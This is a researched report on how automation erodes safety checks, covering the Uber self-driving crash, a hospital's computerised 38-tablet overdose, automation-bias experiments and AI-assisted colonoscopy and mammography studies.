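Uber could have discovered what the operator was doing from its own video. Managers said they checked recordings at random, but admitted that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Managers kept no record of how many recordings they watched, so nobody can say how common phone use was, but 18 cases from infrequent checks should have prompted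 more checks. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Her colleagues had never reported her, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed at Uber were poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. It also listed Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine.

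Only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they saw no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

There is a case for holding the operator responsible, since she knew the rule about phones and would probably have saved Herzberg's life by following it. But she was the last safeguard in a system that others had designed, and her failure was easy to see because it came last and a camera recorded it. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, points out that Uber had ample time and money to build a system that could have avoided the crash, and that it made the cars less safe by removing the "co-pilot". Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reports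 that Uber acknowledged underestimating how hard the operators' job would be. Punishing one operator may deter others from using their phones, but it doesn't make monitoring easier.

### What Uber and the regulators changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It restored all three barriers:

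- Volvo's warning and braking system now stayed on while Uber's software was driving.
- Each car carried two people again, and the one in the driver's seat no longer had to take notes.
- A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the software brake hard to soften a crash, and made it keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the newer software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is limited evidence, because Uber's engineers already knew which situation the software had to handle. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but it was then testing at a little over half its former top speed.

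The NTSB said that the new crew and camera began to address the failures of oversight. It recommended that Uber finish building a formal safety management system, which the company expected to take until 2024. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, to require a safety report from every company that tests self-driving cars, and to evaluate those reports. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had sent one in, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB also asked Arizona to require an application from each company, with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit.

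### Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel

Robotaxi companies have since begun to remove the remaining operator too, which California requires them to do in stages. Under the rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. For ordinary cars, each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists seven kinds of later change that require a modified permit, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation.

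The advantage of this order is that a company must collect evidence while the driver is still there to correct mistakes. But the mileage requirement is a weak test. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, which is more than half a million miles if those were full laps. The software still could not handle a pedestrian who crossed away from a crosswalk. A safety case could be more useful because it lets the regulator ask what will take over each part of the driver's job.

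Tesla also uses mileage as evidence of safety. In July 2026, it cited 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). In August, its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, appeared to be running without supervision (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). By early September, Tesla had reported a total of one million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). These are Tesla's own counts, and the company can decide which incidents are "notable". Even a perfect record over a million miles would be too short to show much about the risk of fatal crashes, since Americans drive roughly 80 to 100 million miles for every road death.

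Remote staff still support these cars. The California DMV now sets licensing and training standards for them and requires companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. From 2028, a state law will require stronger operator support and allow local penalties when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Remote staff can talk to a police officer or help a stranded car, but they are unlikely to notice a pedestrian and brake within a second or two, so the car has to do that itself.

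California can also withdraw permission after a service has started. In November 2026, its DMV banned the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways after recent incidents, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

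## The 38-tablet overdose: medication double-checks in a computerised hospital

Hospitals usually place several checks between a doctor's prescription and the patient. A pharmacist reviews the order, somebody collects the drug, and a nurse compares it with the order before giving it. Many hospitals now use computers for these steps, which has eliminated some errors, such as misread handwriting. In 2013, a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. The hospital's electronic ordering, automatic warnings, dispensing robot and barcode scanning did not prevent the overdose.

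Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician who studies patient safety, interviewed the staff involved and built his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015) around the case. He also described it step by step in a Lean Blog interview, *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015). The hospital fired nobody and the staff spoke to him openly, so his account covers what they were thinking as well as what they did. It still depends on what they remembered, and Wachter works for the institution where the overdose happened.

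### How one tablet became 38½

The boy had a rare genetic disease and had come in for a colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day. The doctor's first order needed a correction, and the pharmacist asked her to change the dose to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. Salber explains in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that the doctor typed "160", but the software reused the unit from her first order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and multiplied 160 mg by the boy's weight. The order therefore came to one tablet for each kilogram he weighed, or about 38½ tablets.

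The design of the ordering screen created this new threat. In Radio Health Journal's *Digitizing Medicine* (2015), Wachter said that the dose unit should be as obvious as whether caps lock is on. He was more interested in the five or six later chances to stop the order.

The first came when the software showed the doctor a warning, which she dismissed. According to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer published on a US government patient-safety website, colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts".

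The order went next to the pharmacist, because the hospital did not let any order go straight from a doctor to a nurse. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a preview of a chapter from Wachter's book, describes his job as signing off every medication order for the children's wards. He too saw a warning and dismissed it. He was sharing a room the size of a camper van with three other pharmacists, and warnings kept appearing about other drugs. He was better placed than anyone to spot the mistake, since he had asked for 160 mg himself. But he may have been looking for the number 160, which the order contained.

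A $7 million robot then collected the tablets. UCSF (2011) described the machines in its new robotic pharmacy, which pick and package single doses and put 12 hours' worth of a patient's drugs on a barcoded plastic ring. Before the robot, a technician would have poured the tablets out of a jar, and Wachter thinks the technician would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. O'Reilly's *The Robot*, another chapter preview, describes technicians in a smaller pharmacy at the hospital who still gathered drugs by hand. A technician's job was to fill orders. Questioning the dose was at most a by-product, like the second pair of eyes on the road that Uber's note-taker provided, so a list of the hospital's safety checks could easily have left it out.

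The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was filling in on a ward she didn't know. The dose looked large to her. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. The number of pills didn't surprise the boy, because his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of them before the procedure. Wachter adds that the nurse didn't want to look foolish and didn't feel free to hold things up. She reasoned that a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved the order, and that she could check it for certain with the barcode scanner. She scanned the first tablet, and the system prompted her to scan 38 more.

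The boy swallowed all the tablets. Staff discovered the error only when he complained of anxiety, confusion and tingling all over his body, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

### What each check compared

| Check | What it compared | Outcome |
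|---|---|---|
| Warning to the doctor | The order with the software's safety rules | Doctor dismissed the warning |
| Pharmacist's review, with a second warning | The order with safety rules and medical knowledge | Pharmacist dismissed the warning and approved the order |
| Dispensing robot | The tablets with the order | They matched |
| Nurse's own judgement | The dose with her experience | It seemed odd, but she trusted the earlier approvals |
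| Barcode scan | The tablets with the order | They matched |

After the pharmacist approved the order, the nurse's judgement was the only remaining check on whether it made sense. The robot and the scanner compared the tablets with the order, so they could not detect an error in the order itself, much as the hourly plot on the *Royal Majesty* could not detect an error in the GPS position.

The scan reassured the nurse, but it gave her no evidence about whether the dose was right. A check provides evidence only if its result would probably have been different had something been wrong, and the system would have required 38½ tablets whether the order came from a research protocol or from a slip on the ordering screen.

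The pharmacist's approval was evidence that the order was correct, but the nurse could not tell how strong that evidence was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all orders as strange as this one are mistakes. If pharmacists stop 90% of the mistakes and pass every correct order, only 9% of the strange orders that reach a nurse are mistakes. If false alarms have made pharmacists so inattentive that they stop only 20%, the figure is 44%. The approval looks the same on the nurse's screen in both cases, so when an earlier check weakens, the people who rely on it may go on trusting it as much as before.

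### Alert fatigue

The two warnings were the only automated checks that could have exposed the overdose, but two trained people clicked past them. A possible explanation is *alert fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to warnings because they see too many, most of them unimportant. Wachter says that doctors and pharmacists at the hospital received tens of thousands of alerts a month, and that the vast majority were false alarms.

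High numbers of alerts are common in other hospitals too. PSNet cites a study in which the monitors at 66 intensive care beds produced more than 2 million alerts in a month. It also cites a *Boston Globe* investigation that linked more than 200 deaths over five years to staff not responding properly to alarms from patient monitors. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, counted about 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed drugs. Inpatients had more than three alerts per drug. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts.

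If 95% of alerts are irrelevant, an attentive doctor will override 95% of them, so an override rate that high does not prove alert fatigue. The important figure is how often people override alerts they should have heeded, and researchers seldom report it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three gave this figure. Only one of the 22 defined a measure of alert fatigue, and that measure was the number of alerts.

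Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This measures barrier erosion, but it works only if somebody records how people respond before the hospital adds more alerts.

The right remedy also depends on why people override an alert. Ray and colleagues describe a study in which doctors were most likely to be wrong when they overrode warnings about drug interactions, although they overrode some other kinds of alert more often. General fatigue should affect responses to every kind of alert about equally, so these doctors may have underestimated how dangerous the interactions were. If so, clearer warnings would help more than fewer warnings, and cutting the number could remove some that patients need.

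Even imperfect alerts prevent some errors. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* cites a US hospital where dosing alerts for psychiatric drugs cut the rate of tenfold dosing errors from 5% to 3%. It also reports that override rates are generally as high as they were more than a decade ago, despite international efforts to improve the alerts.

PSNet suggests removing unimportant alerts and interrupting people only for severe ones. Developers have been reluctant to do this because they fear legal liability if a patient is harmed and there was no warning. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a different approach in software for children's prescriptions. A doctor who enters a dose outside the permitted range must type the same value again instead of just clicking "OK".

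That safeguard might not have worked in San Francisco. The doctor meant to type 160 and would probably have typed it again, because her mistake was in the unit. Having to type "38½ tablets" would have been much more likely to make her stop.

### Experiments on automated aids

The nurse's trust in the scanner is an example of automation bias, which psychologists have studied in the laboratory. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that she and two colleagues published in 1999, in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator. The students had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the gauges and the map were always right, but that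 the aid could be wrong.

Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them. Students with the aid missed 41% of these six on average, while students without it missed 3%. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 65% of these recommendations on average, although the correct information was on the same screen.

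Overall, students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The aid is therefore worth having if every event matters equally, but it may do more harm than good if the events it misses are the dangerous ones.

The students who used the aid relied on it even though they guessed that it announced only about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Too much trust in the aid therefore does not fully explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it fits the nurse's reasoning that a doctor, a pharmacist and a scanner had taken care of the dose.

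Experience does not remove the effect. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots saw a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Wachter has since raised similar concerns about medical AI, discussing in a conversation published by Stanford Medicine how hard it is to keep people engaged when a machine is right most of the time.

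### Experiments on shared checks

A second person should make a check much more reliable if both people work independently. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calculates that two independent inspectors who each find 70% of defects will together find 91%. But people who know that someone else is doing the same task may not work independently, because people tend to put less effort into a task when others share it, which is called *social loafing*.

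In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues tested whether a second person protects against automation bias. They compared 48 pairs with 48 individuals on the same flight simulator, this time all with the automated aid. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each miss 31% of events independently, both should miss the same event less than 10% of the time. But the pairs did no better than the individuals, either at noticing unannounced events or at resisting false recommendations. The test was somewhat hard on the pairs because the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve, though second checkers in real workplaces often have other work too.

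The same experiment tested three ways to reduce how often participants followed false recommendations. Adding the word "Verify" to each prompt made no difference, and telling participants that they must verify every prompt had no clear effect. Training that explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did help. Participants who received it followed 2.59 of the six false recommendations, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The training did not help them notice events that the aid had missed.

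Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured effort directly. Participants cross-checked an automated process while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who shared the job and expected only a team result made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even combined, the partners' results were no better than one person's.

A 25% drop can wipe out most of the benefit of a second person. Suppose one person working alone finds 80% of failures. Two people working independently at that standard would find 96% between them. If each found only 60%, together they would find 84%, just four percentage points more than the one person working alone. In Cymek's experiments, telling participants that they would receive feedback on their individual performance solved the problem. They then monitored about as well as people working alone, and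 the team regained its advantage.

People may also loaf when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. One group worked alone. The other believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but five later defects were left unmarked. The robot group found 3.30 of these five on average, while students working alone found 4.23.

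The two groups spent about the same time on each image, uncovered about the same area of it with the mouse, and rated their own effort equally highly. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people in the robot group looked without fully taking in what they saw. If so, a supervisor who measured time spent on checking would not notice the problem. But the evidence is thin, because the result depends on five defects and a small group of students. By the usual standard, it is significant only in a one-sided test, which considers only a difference in the predicted direction.

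The robot would still have been worth having. Students working without it missed about 19 of the 96 defects. The robot marked 91, and with students as attentive as those in the robot group, about 1.7 defects would have escaped both checks, compared with about 0.8 if they had been as attentive as the students who worked alone. The loss of attention roughly doubled the number of escaped defects, but that increase was small compared with the robot's benefit. The researchers chose the robot's reliability, so the size of the benefit does not carry over to other machines.

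Shared checking sometimes works. In her 2024 study, Cymek asked people to search noisy images for a rare letter, a task modelled on reading mammograms. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. The pairs found 71% of the targets, while people working alone found 40%. Two people working independently, each with a 40% success rate, would together find about 65%, so the pairs did slightly better than that.

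In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner. They spent about 7 seconds on each image, while the first inspectors spent 9. They did not find significantly fewer targets than people working alone, and the pairs still had a clear advantage. In an earlier study by Cymek and a colleague, participants had several tasks at once, and second inspectors who saw their partner's results cut their effort much more. Hiding the first person's answer from the second therefore seems sensible, especially when people are busy.

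The nurse in San Francisco, acting as a second checker, was busy and could see that others had already approved the order. Hiding those approvals might not have prevented the error, because two nurses who separately counted tablets against that order would both have arrived at 38½. To catch the error, the second person would have had to work out the dose from the boy's weight and illness, or compare it with what he took at home.

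### How good the older checks were

Nobody knows whether a technician would have stopped at the twentieth tablet. PSNet's *Looking for Meds in All the Wrong Places* describes a nurse who handled far too much of a drug and carried on. The nurse misread a correct order for 800 mg of phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. The right dose needed four vials, but the nurse took 32 from three dispensing machines and had to use two infusion bags and an extra line to give them. The patient died several minutes later.

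A barcode scan is well suited to catching that kind of error. The order was right and the nurse misread it, so a scanner that counted the vials against the order should have flagged the fifth one. In San Francisco, everyone correctly carried out a wrong order, which scanning could not catch because it only protects patients from mistakes made after the order.

The evidence generally favours computerised systems, but more strongly for some parts than others. PSNet reports that electronic ordering has markedly reduced prescribing errors, largely because it standardises doses, supports doctors' decisions and avoids bad handwriting and copying mistakes. It judges alerts to be only modestly effective. When UCSF announced its robotic pharmacy, it said studies had shown that barcoding and electronic ordering could help reduce errors, but it was not a neutral source because it was presenting its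 own new equipment. Wachter's opinion carries more weight because he has done so much to publicise the overdose. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he said that patients are "far safer with computers than without them". He told GBH that, as a patient, he would expect any hospital he went to to have barcodes.

Manual double-checks were not a strong barrier to begin with. Cymek cites interview studies in which health workers said double-checks can fail in several ways: each person feels less responsible, staff skip the second check when they are short of time, and junior staff defer to senior ones. Interviews cannot show how often this happens, but they suggest that a hospital should not assume two signatures make a dose much safer than one.

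The technician's unofficial check probably helped prevent absurd overdoses but did little to prevent ordinary dosing errors. Somebody pouring out tablets might stop at 20, but would have no reason to stop at two when the right dose was one. The hospital could have kept most of this protection when it bought the robot. For example, the robot could have been set to require a pharmacist to confirm the number before it dispensed more than ten tablets for a single dose. Few orders would exceed that limit, so staff would have little chance to get used to ignoring it.

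Many prescribing systems still lack such limits. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a 2026 survey about electronic medical records, Swiss physicians reported excessive alerts and missing checks on dose size. One wrote that the standard ordering screen allowed dangerously high doses for newborns.

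## Colonoscopy with AI: detection skill when the AI is switched off

Showing that people have become worse at a task since a machine was introduced requires a record of how good they were before. Nobody had such a record for the officers of the *Royal Majesty* or the pharmacists in San Francisco. Colonoscopy clinics often have one, because they routinely measure how often their doctors find what they are looking for.

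In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects its lining, mostly while drawing the camera back out. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer over several years, and removes any they find. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of a doctor's colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, so finding one of a patient's four adenomas counts the same as finding all four.

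A doctor's adenoma detection rate matters because a missed adenoma can become a cancer. Schottinger, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Physician Adenoma Detection Rates with Postcolonoscopy Colorectal Cancer*, followed 735,396 American patients whose colonoscopy had found no cancer. Each extra percentage point in the doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of a later cancer. In a Polish study of 789 doctors, described in Healio's *Improved physician ADR from a baseline of less than 26%* (2025), improvement was clearly linked to fewer later cancers only among doctors who started below 26%. In that group, patients of doctors who improved had 31.8 later cancers per 100,000 person-years, compared with 40.7 for patients of those who didn't.

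Doctors miss 20–26% of adenomas, a type of polyp, in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, a 2026 review. An AI detector analyses the camera's video as the doctor works and draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether the marked area is a polyp and whether to remove it. The doctor also steers the camera, so the detector cannot flag a polyp hidden behind a fold that the doctor never opened up.

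### The Polish study

Four Polish clinics installed an AI detector in late 2021 for a randomised trial. From then on, the appointment date determined whether the AI was on. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement to study a different question from the trial's. They compared how well the doctors did on days without AI with how well they had done before the detector was installed.

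The study compared roughly three months before the AI was installed with three months after, from September 2021 to March 2022. It excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

| | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
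|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of finding none) were 31% lower than before, an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four clinics and rose for only four doctors.

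Doctors still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy. That is mildly reassuring, but they found only about 50 before and 40 after, too few to rule out a modest decline.

### Why this is barrier erosion

The detector was off during the colonoscopies in which detection declined, so it could not have made errors in them. If the AI caused the decline, it did so by changing how the doctors inspected the colon. In a bowtie diagram, the doctor's own inspection is the barrier, and reliance on the AI is a degradation factor, which is something that weakens a barrier.

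A doctor's weaker inspection harms patients when the doctor moves to a clinic without AI, when the detector breaks down, or when the detector misses a polyp that only the doctor can then catch. The harm in the last case is hard to see because the detection rate with AI reflects what the doctor and the detector find together.

The effect looks more like complacency than the deskilling named in the study's title. The doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and someone with decades of experience is unlikely to forget within three months what a polyp looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI left the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when an AI detector was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter to the journal, worry that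 doctors wait for the AI's boxes instead of searching systematically. The distinction matters because attention may recover much faster than a lost skill.

### Objections to the study

The main weakness is the before-and-after design, because other things changed at the clinics. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and the second count excludes the first 100 at each clinic. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the heavier workload as a possible confounder. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

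The results from colonoscopies with AI don't show whether workload caused the decline in detection. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%, though the difference was not statistically significant. A lower rate would be expected if the workload had reduced detection generally, but also if the doctors had become less attentive whether the AI was on or off.

The patients also differed. After the AI was introduced, more of them were men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and doctors find fewer adenomas in younger patients. The statistical adjustment covered both sex and age, although it split age into only two groups, at 60. The records did not give the reason for the colonoscopy for 37% of the patients, so the adjustment could have missed any change in those reasons.

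Detection rates fell most at the two clinics that started with the highest rates, from 39.7% to about 28% at one of them. Unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the drop. They defend the short observation period by arguing that experienced doctors' skills would not otherwise change much in three months. That is reasonable, but the study leaves open whether the effect grows or fades, and because all 19 doctors were experienced, it cannot show what happens to trainees.

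In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the numbers but dispute their meaning. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors who can rely on a detector may spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining or judging what they find. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Their argument would be stronger if the Polish doctors had got better at something else, but the detection rate with AI gives no sign of it.

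In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called the study "hypothesis-generating" and said that researchers still had to determine whether the effect was real. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) similarly concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### Later studies found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested the question prospectively in Norway. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

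| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before getting it.

This study is better evidence than the Polish comparison in some ways, since the researchers planned it in advance and included beginners, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI, and doctors who pay little attention to a detector have little reason to become dependent on it. If complacent doctors mainly overlook tiny growths, a measure that counts only growths of 5 mm or more would miss the decline.

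Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre that had AI detectors in half of its rooms from 2021 to 2023. These doctors also worked both with and without AI, but their detection rate without it did not decline, and those who had started with high rates kept improving. However, three years of ordinary experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

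The evidence therefore leans against a large and lasting loss of skill, but a temporary loss of attention remains plausible. Even so, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a US survey in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

### Detection while the AI is on

The evidence that detectors help while they are running is much stronger. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 randomised trials covering 38,986 patients. The detector used in Poland raised the adenoma detection rate by a relative 26%, and the one used in Norway by 15%.

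Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may exaggerate the benefit. If doctors alternate between AI and no AI, and the AI makes them careless on the days without it, the comparison group looks worse than ordinary practice. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly chosen US Veterans Health Administration facilities that received detectors with 97 that did not. This design largely avoids the problem, because the comparison doctors worked at facilities without the devices and so were unlikely to have come to depend on them. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with detectors and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. After adjustment, having the detectors raised the odds of finding an adenoma by 22%.

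The study could not measure deskilling because it had no record of which colonoscopies used the AI. The agency has since decided to buy detectors for all its facilities, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. This will make it harder to find doctors who have not used the AI for a later comparison.

Not every trial shows that AI improves detection. In Taiwan, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found a significant increase in detection only in one exploratory subgroup, and that increase came from very small adenomas. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detectors reduce cancer cases or deaths, and that the detectors lead doctors to remove more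 harmless polyps.

### When skill loss outweighs the benefit

Suppose the AI raises detection when it is on, but doctors who are used to it do worse when it is off. Whether patients gain on average depends on how often it is off. Write *o* for the original detection rate, *a* for the rate with AI, *s* for the rate without AI after the skill loss, and *u* for the share of colonoscopies done without AI. The average rate is then

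(1 − u) × a + u × s

and it falls below the original rate when

u > (a − o) / (a − s)

The Polish study gives *o* = 28.4% and *s* = 22.4%. The 22% increase in odds from the Veterans study would raise 28.4% to 32.6% with AI. The break-even share is 4.2 / 10.2, or 41%. If doctors did more than 41% of colonoscopies without AI, they would find adenomas in fewer patients than before they had it.

| Assumption | Original | With AI | Without AI, after loss | Break-even share without AI |
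|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish loss, Veterans gain | 28.4% | 32.6% | 22.4% | 41% |
| Half the Polish loss, Veterans gain | 28.4% | 32.6% | 25.4% | 58% |
| No loss, Veterans gain | 28.4% | 32.6% | 28.4% | Never worse |
| Polish figures throughout | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Worse at any share |

The last row attributes the whole decline in the Polish figures to the AI, although the workload may have caused part of it. The first row is more useful for a clinic that keeps its detector on. If the detector were out of action for one colonoscopy in twenty, the average detection rate would be 32.1%, still well above the original rate. But patients examined during the outage would have a doctor whose detection rate was six percentage points lower than before the AI was introduced, which the average would conceal.

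The break-even share for cancer could be lower. If each percentage point in the detection rate changes the risk of a later cancer by 3%, as in Schottinger and colleagues' data, the break-even share is about 37%. But if raising the rate above 26% gives no further protection, as the study of 789 Polish doctors suggests, the rise from 28.4% to 32.6% prevents hardly any cancers, while the fall to 22.4% may allow some. Then, even if only a small share of colonoscopies were done without AI, the harm in those could outweigh the benefit of AI in the rest. That is a pessimistic reading, since neither study followed doctors whose rates fell, and the patients in both differed from those in Budzyń and colleagues' study.

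Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track detection with and without AI separately, and that doctors regularly practise with it switched off. Separate tracking would supply the figures this calculation needs. The Polish doctors were already working without AI about half the time when their detection rate fell, which weakens the case for practice. If their problem was attention, feedback on their own results might help more, as it did in Cymek's experiments on shared monitoring.

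## Breast cancer screening: replacing the second reader with AI

Colonoscopy clinics added AI to a check one doctor was already doing. In breast cancer screening, AI could replace a check entirely, because many countries have two radiologists examine every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Radiologists are scarce, and most scans show no sign of cancer. In Sweden, researchers used AI to choose which scans needed a second radiologist, then followed the women for two years and found that screening had not missed more cancers.

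### What the second reader adds

Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Programmes settle disagreements in different ways. In Germany, if either radiologist finds the scan suspicious, both discuss it with a senior colleague (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In Scotland, a third reader decides. In one Dutch region, the woman is recalled if either reader finds the scan suspicious.

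*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) examined 99,013 scans from that Dutch region, which two radiologists had each read without knowing the other's opinion. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82, which raised the detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 women. The second reader recalled 612 more women to find those 82 cancers, so 530 had a false alarm. The extra invasive cancers were more often low-grade, and some of these might never have caused harm.

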